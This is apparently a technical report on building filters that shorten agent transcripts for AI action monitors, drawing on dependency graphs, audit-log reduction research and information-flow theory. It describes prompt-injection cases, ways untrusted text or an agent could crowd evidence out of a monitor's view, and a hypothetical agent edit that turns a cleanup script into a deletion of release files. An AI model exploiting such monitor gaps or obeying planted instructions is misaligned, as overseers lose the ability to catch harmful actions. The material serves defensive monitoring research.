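For each step $t$, the harness stores a set $R_t$ of the items the step read, a set $W_t$ of the items it wrote, and a mark showing whether the harness could observe everything the step did. An item is the smallest piece of state the harness can track, such as a file, one setting in a file, an environment variable, a database row or a message from another agent. When the agent proposes an action, the filter runs this procedure:

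```
1  view = the proposed action, the checks it depends on,
          and every user message
2  todo = everything that the action and those checks read
3  while todo is not empty:
4      take an item x from todo, needed at step t
5      w = the last step before t that wrote x, if there is one
6      add w to the view, and everything w's tool read to todo
7      add every step between w and t with an incomplete record
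       (if there is no w, start from the beginning)
8  fetch the current value of everything the action will read
9  for each gap, note which steps are missing and what they changed
```

Line 5 follows data dependences, so a later write replaces an earlier one. Line 7 is a precaution, because a step the harness couldn't fully observe might also have changed `x`.

Line 6 follows only what the tool read, because the model may have used anything earlier in the transcript. For example, when the agent edited `build.env`, the editing tool needed only the file and the new text. The procedure therefore takes the text of each tool call as given. If the monitor also has to judge where an argument came from, the designer can add edges for only that argument.

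The control edges in line 1 need a source other than reads and writes, which don't record why the agent went ahead. A script's conditions are visible in its text. For the agent's own checks, the harness can ask the agent which ones it relied on. The agent may name the wrong checks, so the filter should use its answer only to add steps, never to drop them.

Looking up a path should count as reading every link along it, so that the filter keeps the steps that created those links, which a thin slice would omit. A search that finds nothing should also count as a read. Otherwise the record would not connect the agent's search for a lock file to a later step that created one.

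The edges connect steps through the items they share, so they can also link steps in different agents' transcripts. If a subagent proposed `./clean.sh`, the search would still reach the main agent's edit of `build.env`, provided one record covered both agents.

### The view for `clean.sh`

At step 41, the harness reads the script from disk and finds that it loads `build.env` and deletes whatever `BUILD_DIR` names. Assuming a complete record of the test runs, the procedure builds this view:

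| What the filter looks up | What it finds | Added to the view | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and user messages | Steps 41 and 1 | Both, uncut | 70 |
| `clean.sh` | No write during the session | The script's text | 300 |
| `BUILD_DIR` in `build.env` | Last write at step 3 | Step 3 and the current value | 210 |
| Lock file | The agent's check at step 40 | Step 40 | 100 |
| Steps 2 and 4–39 | No write to any of these items | Notes on the gaps | 20 |

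The view totals about 700 tokens, or 1.2% of the transcript. The filter leaves out step 2 because that step only read the old value. Having Claude Fable 5.2 read the view uncached costs just over half a cent, compared with 48 cents for the full transcript.

If the script can take the directory from more than one source, as in the earlier `override` file example, the filter has to look up all of them.

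If the harness can't analyse a command, such as one that runs a compiled program, line 2 has no useful starting point. The filter should then show the full transcript or pass the action to a person.

### When the record has gaps

If the harness couldn't observe which files the test runs wrote, line 7 would add all 36 runs, and the view would grow to about 60,200 tokens, slightly longer than the full transcript.

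The filter can widen the view in stages instead. It already has the current value of `BUILD_DIR` from line 8, which shows what the script will delete, regardless of who set it. It is still unclear whether a test run changed the setting after the agent did. The filter can first add only the test commands, at 20 tokens each, with a note that their effects are unknown. This would bring the view to about 1,420 tokens. It can then add the logs if the monitor requests them, though a test log often doesn't list the files a test wrote.

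This works because the harness can read `build.env` again. It may be unable to reread a price that the agent saw on a website an hour ago, or a remote server's state before another program changed it. For such values, the results of the unobserved steps may be the only evidence, so the filter should include them from the start. If they don't fit, the monitor shouldn't approve an irreversible action based on the remaining steps.

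### Observed, declared and inferred edges

A filter needs to know how far it can trust each edge. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, represents an agent's run as a graph with two sets of edges. Execution edges give the order of events, which any transcript already shows. Dependency edges connect a step to earlier steps whose state it used, and each carries one of three grades:

- An observed edge comes from an access that the transcript shows, such as an edit to a named file.
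- A declared edge comes from extra logging of reads and writes that the transcript omits.
- An inferred edge comes from an assumption. The weakest assumption is that every step used every earlier step.

Under that weakest assumption, a run of $n$ steps has $n(n-1)/2$ edges, and a filter that followed them would keep the whole transcript. In the typical run of each dataset, the observed graphs in Zhao's data had only 0.1% to 1.8% as many edges. At that density, the 41-step `clean.sh` session would have about 1 to 15 edges instead of 820.

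This suggests that views can be short, but a sparse graph can also mean the record missed dependences. In tau-bench, a collection of runs in which agents work with database tools, 18% of the runs had no dependency edges. A filter that treated those graphs as complete would drop every earlier step that line 1 didn't protect.

Even observed edges depend on a rule for choosing the earlier step. For tau-bench, Zhao linked each important write to every earlier database read, because the transcript doesn't show which read the write used. For files and web pages, Zhao linked a step to the most recent earlier access to the same resource. For tau2-bench, a related database collection, Zhao linked a step to the most recent earlier step that had produced an identifier the later step used.

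None of these rules proves that one step relied on another. An agent may open a customer's record, ignore it, and later update the same record for an unrelated reason. A rule that links the two steps adds an unnecessary edge, which makes the view longer. An agent can also rely on a step without touching the same resource again, as when it reads a path in a directory listing and types it into a command thirty steps later. Matching identifiers would catch that dependence, but matching files would miss it, and a missing edge can hide the danger.

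### Real edges and rewired ones

Zhao tested whether dependency edges help predict which runs fail. The data came from the two database collections, three collections of software engineering work and one of web browsing. A simple statistical model first received only counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. It then also received four numbers that summarise the dependency graph: the edges per step, the length of the longest chain, the largest share of the run that relied directly on any one step, and the largest share that any one step relied on. The last number also matters for filtering, because when it is high, checking a single step means reading much of the run.

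For comparison, Zhao rewired each graph so that every step kept the same number of edges to earlier steps, but the edges pointed to different steps. The scores below give the chance that the model ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Counts only | With recorded edges | With rewired edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
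| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 |

Recorded edges improved prediction on three of the six datasets, but rewired edges did about as well. Zhao had predicted that the recorded edges would predict better. They scored 0.0003 lower on average than the rewired edges, and no dataset showed a clear difference between the two after correction for multiple tests. A graph that linked each step only to the one before it also did better than the recorded edges on three datasets.

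Recorded edges may still be useful for choosing text, because the result is about predicting failure from the shape of a graph, which is a different task from reading the steps that the edges lead to. Suppose someone rewires the `clean.sh` graph so that step 41 depends on a test run at step 17 instead of the edit at step 3. The four summary numbers would hardly change, and two of them can't change under this kind of rewiring. But a filter that followed the new edge would show the monitor a test log instead of the edit that makes the deletion dangerous.

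Because of this result, a designer can't cite better failure prediction as evidence that the edges in a graph-based filter lead to the right steps. Zhao also notes that no large collection of agent runs has reliable labels for what each step relied on, that the runs were short, and that most of the observed reliance was local. These datasets therefore test long dependences least, such as the 38-step one in `clean.sh`. A more direct test would compare how a monitor performs on views built from recorded edges and on views of the same length built from rewired ones.

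### Asking a model for the missing edges

Where the record has gaps, a language model can guess the dependences. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, use this method to defend agents against planted instructions. Their system builds its graphs from the agent's record in six steps:

1. It arranges the prompts, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and the results in the order they occurred. This is the control-flow graph.
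2. A language model reads the earlier prompts and results and infers which of them led the agent to choose each tool. The system adds these links as control dependences.
3. The system copies the parts that carry data into a data-flow graph and leaves out the agent's reasoning.
4. The language model infers which prompt or result supplied each argument.
5. A registry of tools adds effects that the transcript doesn't show, such as the local folder that `git clone` creates.
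6. The system merges the data edges and the control dependences into one program dependence graph.

In AgentArmor, "control dependence" is a model's inference about why the agent chose a tool. The term has a stricter meaning in program slicing, where the dependence follows from the paths a program can take.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to search for emails from Alex. One of the emails contains an instruction to pay Alex ten dollars, and the agent proposes the payment. The inferred edges trace the search to the user, but they trace the payment tool, the payee and the amount to the email. AgentArmor labels the email as untrusted, passes that label along the edges and blocks the payment. A rule that only matched text could mistakenly trace the payee to the user's request, because the name "Alex" also appears there.

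On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email and banking, AgentArmor cut the share of successful attacks from 41% to 3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 72%. These figures measure the graph, the trust labels and the blocking rules together, so they don't show how many of the inferred edges were right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the inference can be wrong. Many of the remaining failures came from requests to follow whatever instructions a file contained. The graph can correctly trace an action to such a file without showing whether the user meant to allow it.

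The inference also takes a lot of compute. Building the graphs took 13,609 tokens and about 14.5 seconds, or 69.6% of the 20.9-second runtime. For each new action, the model reads all the earlier prompts and results, so a filter built this way has to process the full transcript before it can shorten it.

For ordinary programs, researchers have directly measured the accuracy of inferred edges. In *LLM as an Execution Estimator*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a partial record of a Java program's run and asked which step had last set a particular value. The record covered the program's own code but not the libraries it called. Their system also generated a tiny program with similar library calls, recorded its full run and gave the model that record as an example.

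The system found the right step in 80.3%, 91.1% and 98.3% of cases on three benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, accuracy was 93.9% for basic operations but only 68.5% for aliases, where two names refer to the same object. Without the examples from the tiny programs, accuracy on aliases fell to 43.5%. If each edge is right 80.3% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three edges is entirely right only about 52% of the time.

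A model can also slice an unfamiliar script that is too long to show in full. *SliceMate* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has one model agent propose a slice, another check it for irrelevant and missing statements, and a third restore what is missing using only the original code. The check for missing statements comes after the check for irrelevant ones, so it can catch a mistaken removal. A slice cost about 15 cents on large programs, which averaged 2,106 statements. That is reasonable for a script the agent runs once, but the cost would add up if the filter repeated the slicing before every action. Since `clean.sh` is only 300 tokens long, showing all of it is cheaper and safer.

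Inferred edges are therefore useful for adding steps to a view, but a missing edge isn't a good reason to drop a step. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution when tracing a user's complaint back to the step that caused it. If a step looks relevant but the graph has no path from it to the complaint, *SIRCA* gives it a weak connection (strength 0.12) so that a missing edge alone doesn't rule it out. A filter could likewise keep a step that mentions `build.env` even if no edge leads to it, and label it unconnected.

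### Replaying the agent's decision

*AGORA* finds dependences another way, by replaying the agent's decision with one earlier step removed. This test misses a dependence when the information appears twice, because the other copy remains after the step is removed.

Testing pairs of steps would catch a single duplicate, but 40 steps form 780 pairs. Even testing steps one at a time is expensive. In the evenly growing session from the cost calculation, every test reprocesses all the text after the removed step, because the cache no longer matches it. On Fable 5.2, 40 tests before one action would cost about $9.60 in input, compared with 48 cents for one uncached reading of the transcript. The designer would also have to repeat each test, because an agent may propose a different action by chance even when its history is unchanged.

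One method in AgentArmor's appendix measures how the probabilities of the model's possible outputs change when a document is missing. This can detect an influence too weak to change the action, but it requires access to those probabilities. Wang and colleagues rated the method as very efficient and moderately accurate but gave no error rates. For their own system, they chose to have a language model infer dependence.

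The more serious problem for an action monitor is that replay identifies the agent's reasons, which can differ from the causes of an action's effect. If the filter removed step 3 from the history and asked the agent again, the agent would probably still propose `./clean.sh`, because the user asked for a cleanup. The test would then mark the edit to `build.env` as irrelevant, even though that edit determines which directory the script deletes.

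Running the command on a copy of the disk would show the monitor the loss of `/srv/releases` before it approved the real command. But copying a large disk takes time, and a trial run can't safely include a payment or an email. Rerunning software to find its dependences can also fail. In the study by Pei and colleagues, a method that reran programs with more recording found only 5.03% of the dependences on the hardest benchmark, mainly because many runs timed out or ran out of memory.

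Jiang and colleagues avoid replaying the agent by asking a model to judge up to four hypothetical repairs to a failed run, so the outcome is only a model's prediction of what would have happened. The method also starts from a complaint or a known failure, which a monitor that reviews actions before they run doesn't have.

### Organising evidence without removing it

A graph can help a monitor even if the filter removes very little. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), which ordinary code builds without a language model. In a transcript, EBG splits the agent's messages into paragraphs and pairs each tool call with its result. It then groups these pieces with the user request they served, collects the groups into tasks, and links tasks that follow or refer to one another. In a code repository, it groups each result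 with the conditions and operations that produce it, and links functions that call each other or exchange data.

Sun and colleagues tested EBG on their own benchmark, AgentMonBench, which has three subsets of 100 examples each. SpecGAP removes requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer covers. SilentSwap changes five behaviours in the code without breaking the existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions that stop just before the user objected, and the monitor has to identify the decision that needed the user's attention.

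Eight models acted as monitors: three versions of GPT-5.6, two DeepSeek models, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Averaging the published scores over the eight gives these results for locating the right evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Subset | Original material | With EBG |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.389 | 0.484 |
| SilentSwap | 0.405 | 0.558 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.505 | 0.564 |

Every model located evidence better with EBG on all three subsets. Across all nine measures, which also covered how well the models described what they found, EBG scored higher in 67 of 72 comparisons and tied in one. With EBG, GPT-5.6 Terra described the decision slightly less well on FeedbackTrace (0.508 against 0.513) and chose slightly weaker evidence (0.565 against 0.588). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse on two of the SpecGAP measures.

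But a graph doesn't always help. RepoGraph, another tool that links pieces of code, located evidence less well than plain text search for seven of the eight models on SpecGAP.

FeedbackTrace is the subset most like an action monitor's work, and its sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues divided them into thirds by length and compared three of the models. With the original transcripts, the share of sessions in which a model cited a correct piece of evidence fell from 66.7% in the shortest third to 42.2% in the longest. Longer sessions may also be harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. EBG added 10.8 points in the longest third, where all three models improved. In the two shorter thirds, results were mixed, and one model did worse in each. The `clean.sh` transcript would belong in the longest third, which starts at about 47,500 tokens.

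These monitors were told that every session contained a decision worth raising. In a separate test, only half of the sessions contained one. With EBG, GLM-5.3's miss rate on FeedbackTrace fell from 54% to 46%, and its false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna missed only 6% with EBG but raised false alarms on 84% of the sessions that needed no warning. EBG increased the false alarm rate only for Luna on SilentSwap, from 52% to 58%. There were only 50 sessions of each kind, so one session changes a rate by two percentage points.

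The gains on FeedbackTrace probably come more from arranging the text than from shortening it, because EBG keeps the original text of every group. When Sun and colleagues kept the same groups but listed them without tasks or links, the score for supporting evidence fell by 0.05 to 0.13 in the three models they tested. A designer who can't justify dropping text could still help the monitor by placing related steps together. For `clean.sh`, the designer could show the edit, the script and the proposed command next to each other, followed by the rest of the transcript.

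EBG's groups don't show which text is safe to omit. The links between tasks record order and explicit references, but not which files a step read or wrote. All 41 steps of the `clean.sh` session serve a single user request, so EBG would probably put them in one task and give the monitor nearly the whole transcript. If the packaging test had been a separate request, the edit and the deletion would probably fall into different tasks, with nothing to show that the edit determined the effect of the deletion.

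The transcript view also omits the system instructions at the start and any user message that doesn't belong to a group. If a user wrote "leave the releases alone" while the agent was busy, and the agent neither replied to it nor acted on it, the view could omit that message. Line 1 of the selection procedure prevents this by keeping every user message, whether or not an edge leads to it. A designer should also include any standing limits from the system instructions.

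## Shrinking an event log without losing causes

The selection procedure for `clean.sh` needs a list of the files that each test run changed, which the operating system can supply. Linux and Windows can both log each time a process (a running program) reads or writes a file, starts another program or uses the network. Investigators of computer break-ins have used such logs for over twenty years, and the logs' size is a constant problem. *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reported more than a million events a day on an average desktop computer and 10 to 100 times as many on a server. Investigators therefore need ways to discard events without losing the chain of causes behind an attack.

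### Following an intrusion backwards

Xu and colleagues credit the basic method to King and Chen, whose 2003 tool BackTracker starts from a sign of intrusion, such as a modified system file. It reads the log backward and builds a graph, keeping each event that could have affected something already in the graph early enough to contribute to that sign. If a process wrote the suspicious file at three o'clock, a file it read at two may be a cause, but a file it read at four can't be. The result is a dynamic slice with files and processes in place of variables. BackTracker identifies a file by its number on the disk, so it can still trace a file that has been renamed or given a second name.

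On a machine that King and Chen had left open to attack, they noticed a modified login program. BackTracker reduced that day's log in stages:

| What remains | Objects | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log, 24 hours | 155,344 | 1,204,166 |
| Backward trace from the login program | 5,281 | 9,825 |
| The same, without files that programs only read | 575 | 1,014 |
| The same, without helper processes and four named files | 24 | 28 |

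The 28 events show an attacker entering through the web server and downloading a malicious program, which one of the researchers, out of curiosity, later ran.

The backward trace is sound for the kinds of event that BackTracker logs. Hiding files that programs only read can't break a chain within the log, because no logged event affected those files. Hiding helper processes is also safe, because they only do a small job for the process that started them and return the result to it.

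The other filters are heuristics. One of the four named files is the shell's command history, which each new shell reads and each old one writes, so every shell depends on all earlier ones. These dependences are real, so hiding the file could hide one that mattered. BackTracker also ignores weak influences, such as a new filename appearing in a directory, because an attacker would find it hard to do much with them alone.

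These rules hide some information that a monitor needs. The rule for read-only files would hide `clean.sh` because nothing changed the script during the session. Hiding it breaks no causal chain, but the monitor needs the script's text. The lock-file check at step 40 depends on whether a filename exists, and BackTracker treats that kind of influence as weak.

### When two events can become one

Xu and colleagues shrink the log before anyone knows where a trace will start. Suppose two events of the same type both carry information from $u$ to $v$, as when a process writes to the same file twice. The first lasts from $s_1$ to $e_1$ and the second from $s_2$ to $e_2$. Their method, causality-preserving reduction, merges the two into one event lasting from $s_1$ to $e_2$ if:

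1. No event that carries information into $u$ overlaps the time between $e_1$ and $e_2$.
2. No event that carries information out of $v$ overlaps the time between $s_1$ and $s_2$.

Under these conditions, $u$ had nothing new to pass on the second time, and nothing used $v$ in between. In the following example, a program called `build` writes a report and another called `upload` sends it to a website:

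| Time | Event | Flow of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `build` reads `config` | `config` → `build` |
| 2 | `build` reads `config` again | `config` → `build` |
| 3 | `build` writes `report` | `build` → `report` |
| 4 | `build` reads `keys`, a file of passwords | `keys` → `build` |
| 5 | `upload` reads `report` | `report` → `upload` |
| 6 | `build` writes `report` again | `build` → `report` |

Events 1 and 2 can be merged because nothing changed `config` between them and `build` hadn't yet passed anything on. Events 3 and 6 can't be merged, because event 4 brought new information into `build` and event 5 took information out of `report`.

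The passwords could have reached `report` only at time 6, after `upload` had read it. Merging the two writes into one event lasting from time 3 to time 6 would create a false path, in which the passwords enter `build` at time 4, pass into `report` during the long write and reach `upload` at time 5. A monitor might then flag a leak that never happened. Dropping event 6 as a repeat of event 3 would be worse, because it would remove the real path from `keys` to `report`. If the agent later proposed to publish the report, the monitor would have no sign that it might contain passwords.

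Xu and colleagues tested the method on a month of logs from 31 computers in a corporate research laboratory. The logs held over 10 billion events, and the method shrank them by an average factor of 2.27. For programming tools on Linux, probably the closest match to a coding agent's work, the factor was 3.16.

They then traced backwards from 20,000 randomly chosen events and found no false links. Merging all similar events within ten seconds of each other shrank the logs less and added false links to 2,778 of the traces (13.9%). A looser version of their own method, which ignores the order of events within intense bursts of activity, raised the reduction factor to 3.33 and added false links to only 45 traces.

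### Keeping what can reach what

*Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) showed that this merging rule is stricter than it needs to be. Many programs alternate between reading one file and writing another. The rule can't merge any of these events, because there is always a write between two reads and a read between two writes. But if the first file never changes, reading it again can't introduce a new cause.

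Their algorithm therefore drops repeated events that add no new cause. When a new cause reaches an object, the algorithm gives the object a new version only if something has already used the current one. It drops an event from $u$ to $v$ if the current version of $u$ already has a link to $v$.

In the six-event example, the algorithm still keeps both writes to `report`, because `keys` is a new cause. If event 4 were instead a third read of `config`, the algorithm would drop events 2, 4 and 6, leaving the chain `config` → `build` → `report` → `upload`. The earlier rule would still leave five events.

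Hossain and colleagues prove that a backward trace through the reduced log, from any object at any time, finds the same objects as one through the original log. A forward trace does too if it starts when a new cause reached the object. They call this standard full dependence. A looser standard, source dependence, preserves only links to sources, which are objects with no recorded causes, such as network connections and files that existed before logging began.

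They tested both on five sets of logs. Two came from desktop computers in an exercise where one team played the attackers, and three from servers in a small university laboratory. The largest set had 72.6 million events.

| Method | Average reduction factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction, as reimplemented | 1.8 | 1.6–2.7 |
| Full dependence | 7 | 4.6–15.4 |
| Source dependence | 9.2 | 5.4–19.1 |

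The software processed nearly a million events per second on one laptop core, so a harness could probably run it while the agent works.

The guarantee covers which objects can affect which, but not the values they pass on, and this is a serious gap for a monitor. Suppose a setup script writes `/srv/build` to `build.env` and then replaces it with `/srv/releases`, without reading anything in between. The second write has the same causes as the first, so the algorithm drops it. A filter that relies on the remaining event would show the monitor the outdated path. The harness should therefore keep the last write to every file, or reread the file before the action. Source dependence can also drop an intermediate step if the same sources had already reached the file by another route.

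### What the smaller logs lost

*On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) compared five methods on logs of six attacks. Three are described above. The fourth, garbage collection, removes records of things that no longer exist and that nothing else depended on. The fifth, the paper's own LogApprox, learns patterns in the filenames a program routinely uses and merges files that fit the same pattern.

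They used three measures. The lossless measure is the share of all events that the smaller log keeps, so every deletion counts as a loss. The causality-preserving measure counts only events that carry a distinct flow of information, roughly by Xu and colleagues' rule. The attack-preserving measure narrows this to events that belong to the attack and don't also occur in normal activity. The reduction factors here come from a separate, larger log:

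| Method | Reduction factor | Causality-preserving | Attack-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction | 1.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | 1.6 | At least 91% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | 2.87 | 36% at worst, 90% or more in four attacks | 100% |
| Full dependence | 6.6 | 6–95% for both dependence methods | 7–94% for both |
| Source dependence | 11.2 | As above | As above |

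The dependence methods score low because the measure counts missing events, not broken chains, and these methods deliberately drop events when another event preserves the connection. Causality-preserving reduction scores 100% because the measure is based on its rule. The study does show that an investigator with the smaller logs would have far less detail about what happened along each chain, which matters for questions other than where an attack came from.

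LogApprox's perfect score doesn't show that it keeps everything an action monitor needs, because the measure ignores anything that resembles normal activity, and editing a settings file to fix a test is normal for a coding agent. LogApprox can also merge files whose names are at least 70% alike and whose paths differ in at most one directory. If a program read `app.tar` from both `/srv/build` and `/srv/releases`, the log could record only that it read `/srv/*/app.tar`, omitting the directory name that the monitor needs.

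A designer who only wants to save disk space can avoid these losses by compressing the log. *SEAL* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a compressed format that returns the same query results as the original, and 89% of queries ran faster on it. But compression doesn't shorten the text a monitor reads.

### Merging repeats in a transcript

Agents produce many repeats. An agent that is waiting for a job on a cluster may ask for its status fifty times and get the same answer to all but the last request. A filter can replace a later copy with a short note that points to the first if all of these conditions hold:

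1. The command and its output are the same, apart from fields such as timestamps that the designer has listed in advance.
2. Nothing that the command reads is known to have changed between the two runs.
3. Both runs finished, and neither changed anything that a later step could use.
4. The note states which steps it covers and that they were separate observations.

The second condition matters for tests. "All tests passed" may appear both before and after an edit, but only the later result is evidence about the edited code, so the filter should keep both.

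The fourth limits a merged entry to what the agent observed. If the agent looked for a lock file at steps 10 and 40 and found none, the entry should record that two checks found none, not that there was no lock file from step 10 to step 40, because another program could have created and removed one in between. The latest check should stay in full if the proposed action depends on it.

In the `clean.sh` session, the 36 test runs average about 1,650 tokens each. If 30 of them met the conditions, replacing 29 with 20-token notes would cut the transcript from 60,000 tokens to about 12,700. Following recorded dependences cut it to 700. But merging doesn't require knowing which action the agent will propose, so the filter can shorten each repeat as it arrives and leave the cached text before it unchanged.

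An event that occurs only once can't be merged with another, but its rarity is no reason to drop it. Hossain and colleagues reduce only reads, writes and the loading of program code, and keep every other event, including deletions, renames and permission changes. On their Linux desktop, reads and writes made up 98.6% of the log, so keeping the rest took little space. A transcript filter can keep the same kinds of step, along with edits to settings and all user messages. A filter that treated rare events as noise would lose the edit at step 3, which happened once in 41 steps.

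### What a system log leaves out

A system log can show that a process read a file, but not which words in the file influenced a language model. The harness runs as one process for the whole session and reads every tool result, so a backward trace from step 41 that went through it would return nearly the whole session. Michael and colleagues describe the general problem, called dependency explosion, in which a long-running process seems to depend on everything it has read.

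The harness can reduce the problem by marking where each tool call begins and ends, so that each call is a separate unit in the log. The log would then show which files each test run changed, but not why the model proposed the cleanup. Even a record of what influenced the model wouldn't settle whether the agent was right to act, because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

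*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a recent system for running agents, joins the two kinds of record by linking model calls, tool calls, system operations and human approvals in one audit trail. It saves a record of each outside operation before sending it. If a crash hides the result, the system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the operation. A filter could use these links to connect a command with its effects, but it should never merge a call with an unknown outcome into a series of successful ones. Zhang doesn't claim that the system can stop untrusted text from changing a model's plan.

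BackTracker cannot trace information that passes through a person's memory. If an intruder steals a password and logs in with it later, the log contains both sessions but no link between them. Similarly, when an agent copies a path from a directory listing into a later command, a system log doesn't link the two, so a filter that works from such logs should also search the transcript for the command's values.

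## Protecting the filter from what it filters

When a filter searches the transcript for the values in a command, the text of tool results affects what the monitor sees. Some of that text comes from web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote. The agent also affects the selection through the commands it issues and what it reports about them. Cues the filter relies on, such as length, wording and position, may work well on ordinary transcripts because nobody wrote the text with the filter in mind. They can stop working when whoever wrote the text benefits from the filter leaving something out.

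The same failure can happen by accident. In the `clean.sh` session, test logs filled the token budget and pushed out the edit at step 3. But a designer can infer little about the failure rate under attack from the accidental rate, because an attacker would look for the cases that fail.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define a property called noninterference. A group of users $G$ doesn't interfere with a user $u$ if nothing the group does affects what $u$ sees. Let $w$ be any sequence of commands, $p_G(w)$ the same sequence without $G$'s commands, and $[\![w]\!]_u$ the output that $u$ sees after $w$. The requirement is

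$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![p_G(w)]\!]_u \quad \text{for every } w.$$

The definition also applies to particular commands, such as those that create, change or delete a given file. If these commands don't interfere with $u$ and the file didn't exist at the start, the system will always report to $u$ that the file doesn't exist.

For a filter, $G$ is every source the designer doesn't trust, and $u$ is the monitor. Full noninterference would be too strict, because the monitor could never see an email, even when a payment's account number came from one. A more practical requirement is that untrusted text may add itself to the view but may not remove anything else. Let $\mathrm{purge}(\tau_{<k})$ be the transcript with the untrusted text blanked out and everything else unchanged, including the agent's later commands. Let $E(v)$ be the entries in a view $v$ that come from other sources. Then the filter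 $\varphi$ should satisfy

$$E(\varphi(\mathrm{purge}(\tau_{<k}), a_k, s_k)) \subseteq E(\varphi(\tau_{<k}, a_k, s_k)).$$

A filter that fills 10,000 tokens with the newest entries doesn't meet this condition, because blanking out a long web page would make room for an older step.

Untrusted text can also affect the view through the agent. If the agent changes a setting because of something on a web page, the monitor should see the change. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) covers systems that permit influence only along certain routes. In its example, the private side of a device may send messages to a network only through an encryption unit, or through a bypass that carries the address headers. A filter's designer could likewise permit two routes from a web page to the view: a short excerpt of the page, and the harness's record of what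 the agent did after reading it.

### Influence without copying

To find the forbidden routes, a designer has to look for two kinds of information flow. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* illustrates them with a program that must keep a number secret. The statement `leak = secret` is an explicit flow, because it copies the number. An implicit flow reveals something without copying it:

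```
if secret % 2 == 0: leak = 0
else: leak = 1
```

Neither assignment uses `secret`, but the final value of `leak` shows whether the number is even or odd. In program slicing terms, an explicit flow follows data dependences, and an implicit flow also involves a control dependence.

A simple filter can contain both:

```
1  view = [action] + user_messages
2  view.add(page)
3  if length(view) < 2000:
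4      view.add(settings_edit)
```

Line 2 copies a web page into the view, which the requirement allows. In line 4, the page's length determines whether the monitor sees the edit, even though the line copies nothing from the page. Checking only where the words in the view came from would miss this dependence. Adding the edit before the page, in space reserved for it, removes the dependence.

If a language model chooses the relevant steps, anything it reads can influence which steps it leaves out. It is safer for ordinary code to choose a core of steps from the harness's records. The model can then add steps in a separate part of the view, but it can't remove any from the core.

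### Four weaknesses and their guards

Large amounts of text can displace evidence from a view of limited size. A filter can guard against this by reserving space that only the evidence can use, and it needs to do so for every shared limit. OpenAI's original filter reserved tokens for tool evidence, but that evidence still shared the 40-entry limit with the agent's messages.

A designer can also limit the length of the untrusted text. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that learns from earlier runs what an agent's normal actions look like. It sends unclear cases to a language model, which sees only a short excerpt of each untrusted source that supplied an argument for the action. In tests on seven kinds of agent, the defence blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and let 96.4% of harmless runs through. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model, so these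 rates mostly measure the earlier checks. The results were worse for the GitHub and shopping agents, partly because the excerpt was sometimes too short to tell a genuine value from a planted one.

**Indirection.** Storing a value in a file can hide where it came from. In *SPA*'s example, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. By then, the account number seems to come from the agent's own storage. The guard is to track reads and writes and keep a label of origin with each stored item. *SPA* restores that label whenever the agent retrieves the item. In a test with sequences of related requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. The agent retrieved the stored results that later requests needed in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without the label checks.

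A search for matching text is a poor substitute for a record of the agent's reads and writes. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing finished runs, points out that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read. A reworded instruction in a notes file may share no phrase with the web page it came from, but the record would still show the step that wrote the file and the later step that read it.

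A harm can be split across many small actions, as with the forty refunds. The harness can guard against this by keeping its own running total, since a total stated in the transcript could be wrong. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests such a rule for a device that an agent may adjust at most twice in six hours. The monitor flagged the third of three adjustments made at hours 0, 2 and 5, and correctly ignored later ones that were further apart. The researchers wrote this log themselves because none of the three collections of agent runs they studied had real timestamps, so the test shows that the rule works as written but not how much harm it would prevent. A running total also misses any kind of harm it wasn't set up to count.

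**Misstatement.** Labels and summaries can be wrong about what happened, so they need to be checked against a record made outside the agent. *Agent-Sentry* has the agent report the source of each argument, but it also searches the raw text of earlier untrusted results. If the agent attributes an account number to the user and the same number appears in an email, the search reveals the conflict. Summaries need a similar rule. *SPA* treats a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, even if an isolated model wrote it. Dropping the agent's prose to prevent persuasion also removes some false claims, but labels and summaries that reach the monitor another way still need checking.

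### Matching results to requests

Even a record made outside the agent contains text that other people wrote. Kekatos and colleagues examined this problem with a monitor rule that flagged a bank transfer unless the payee had appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in account data. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of email and banking tasks, so no agent could adapt to the rule.

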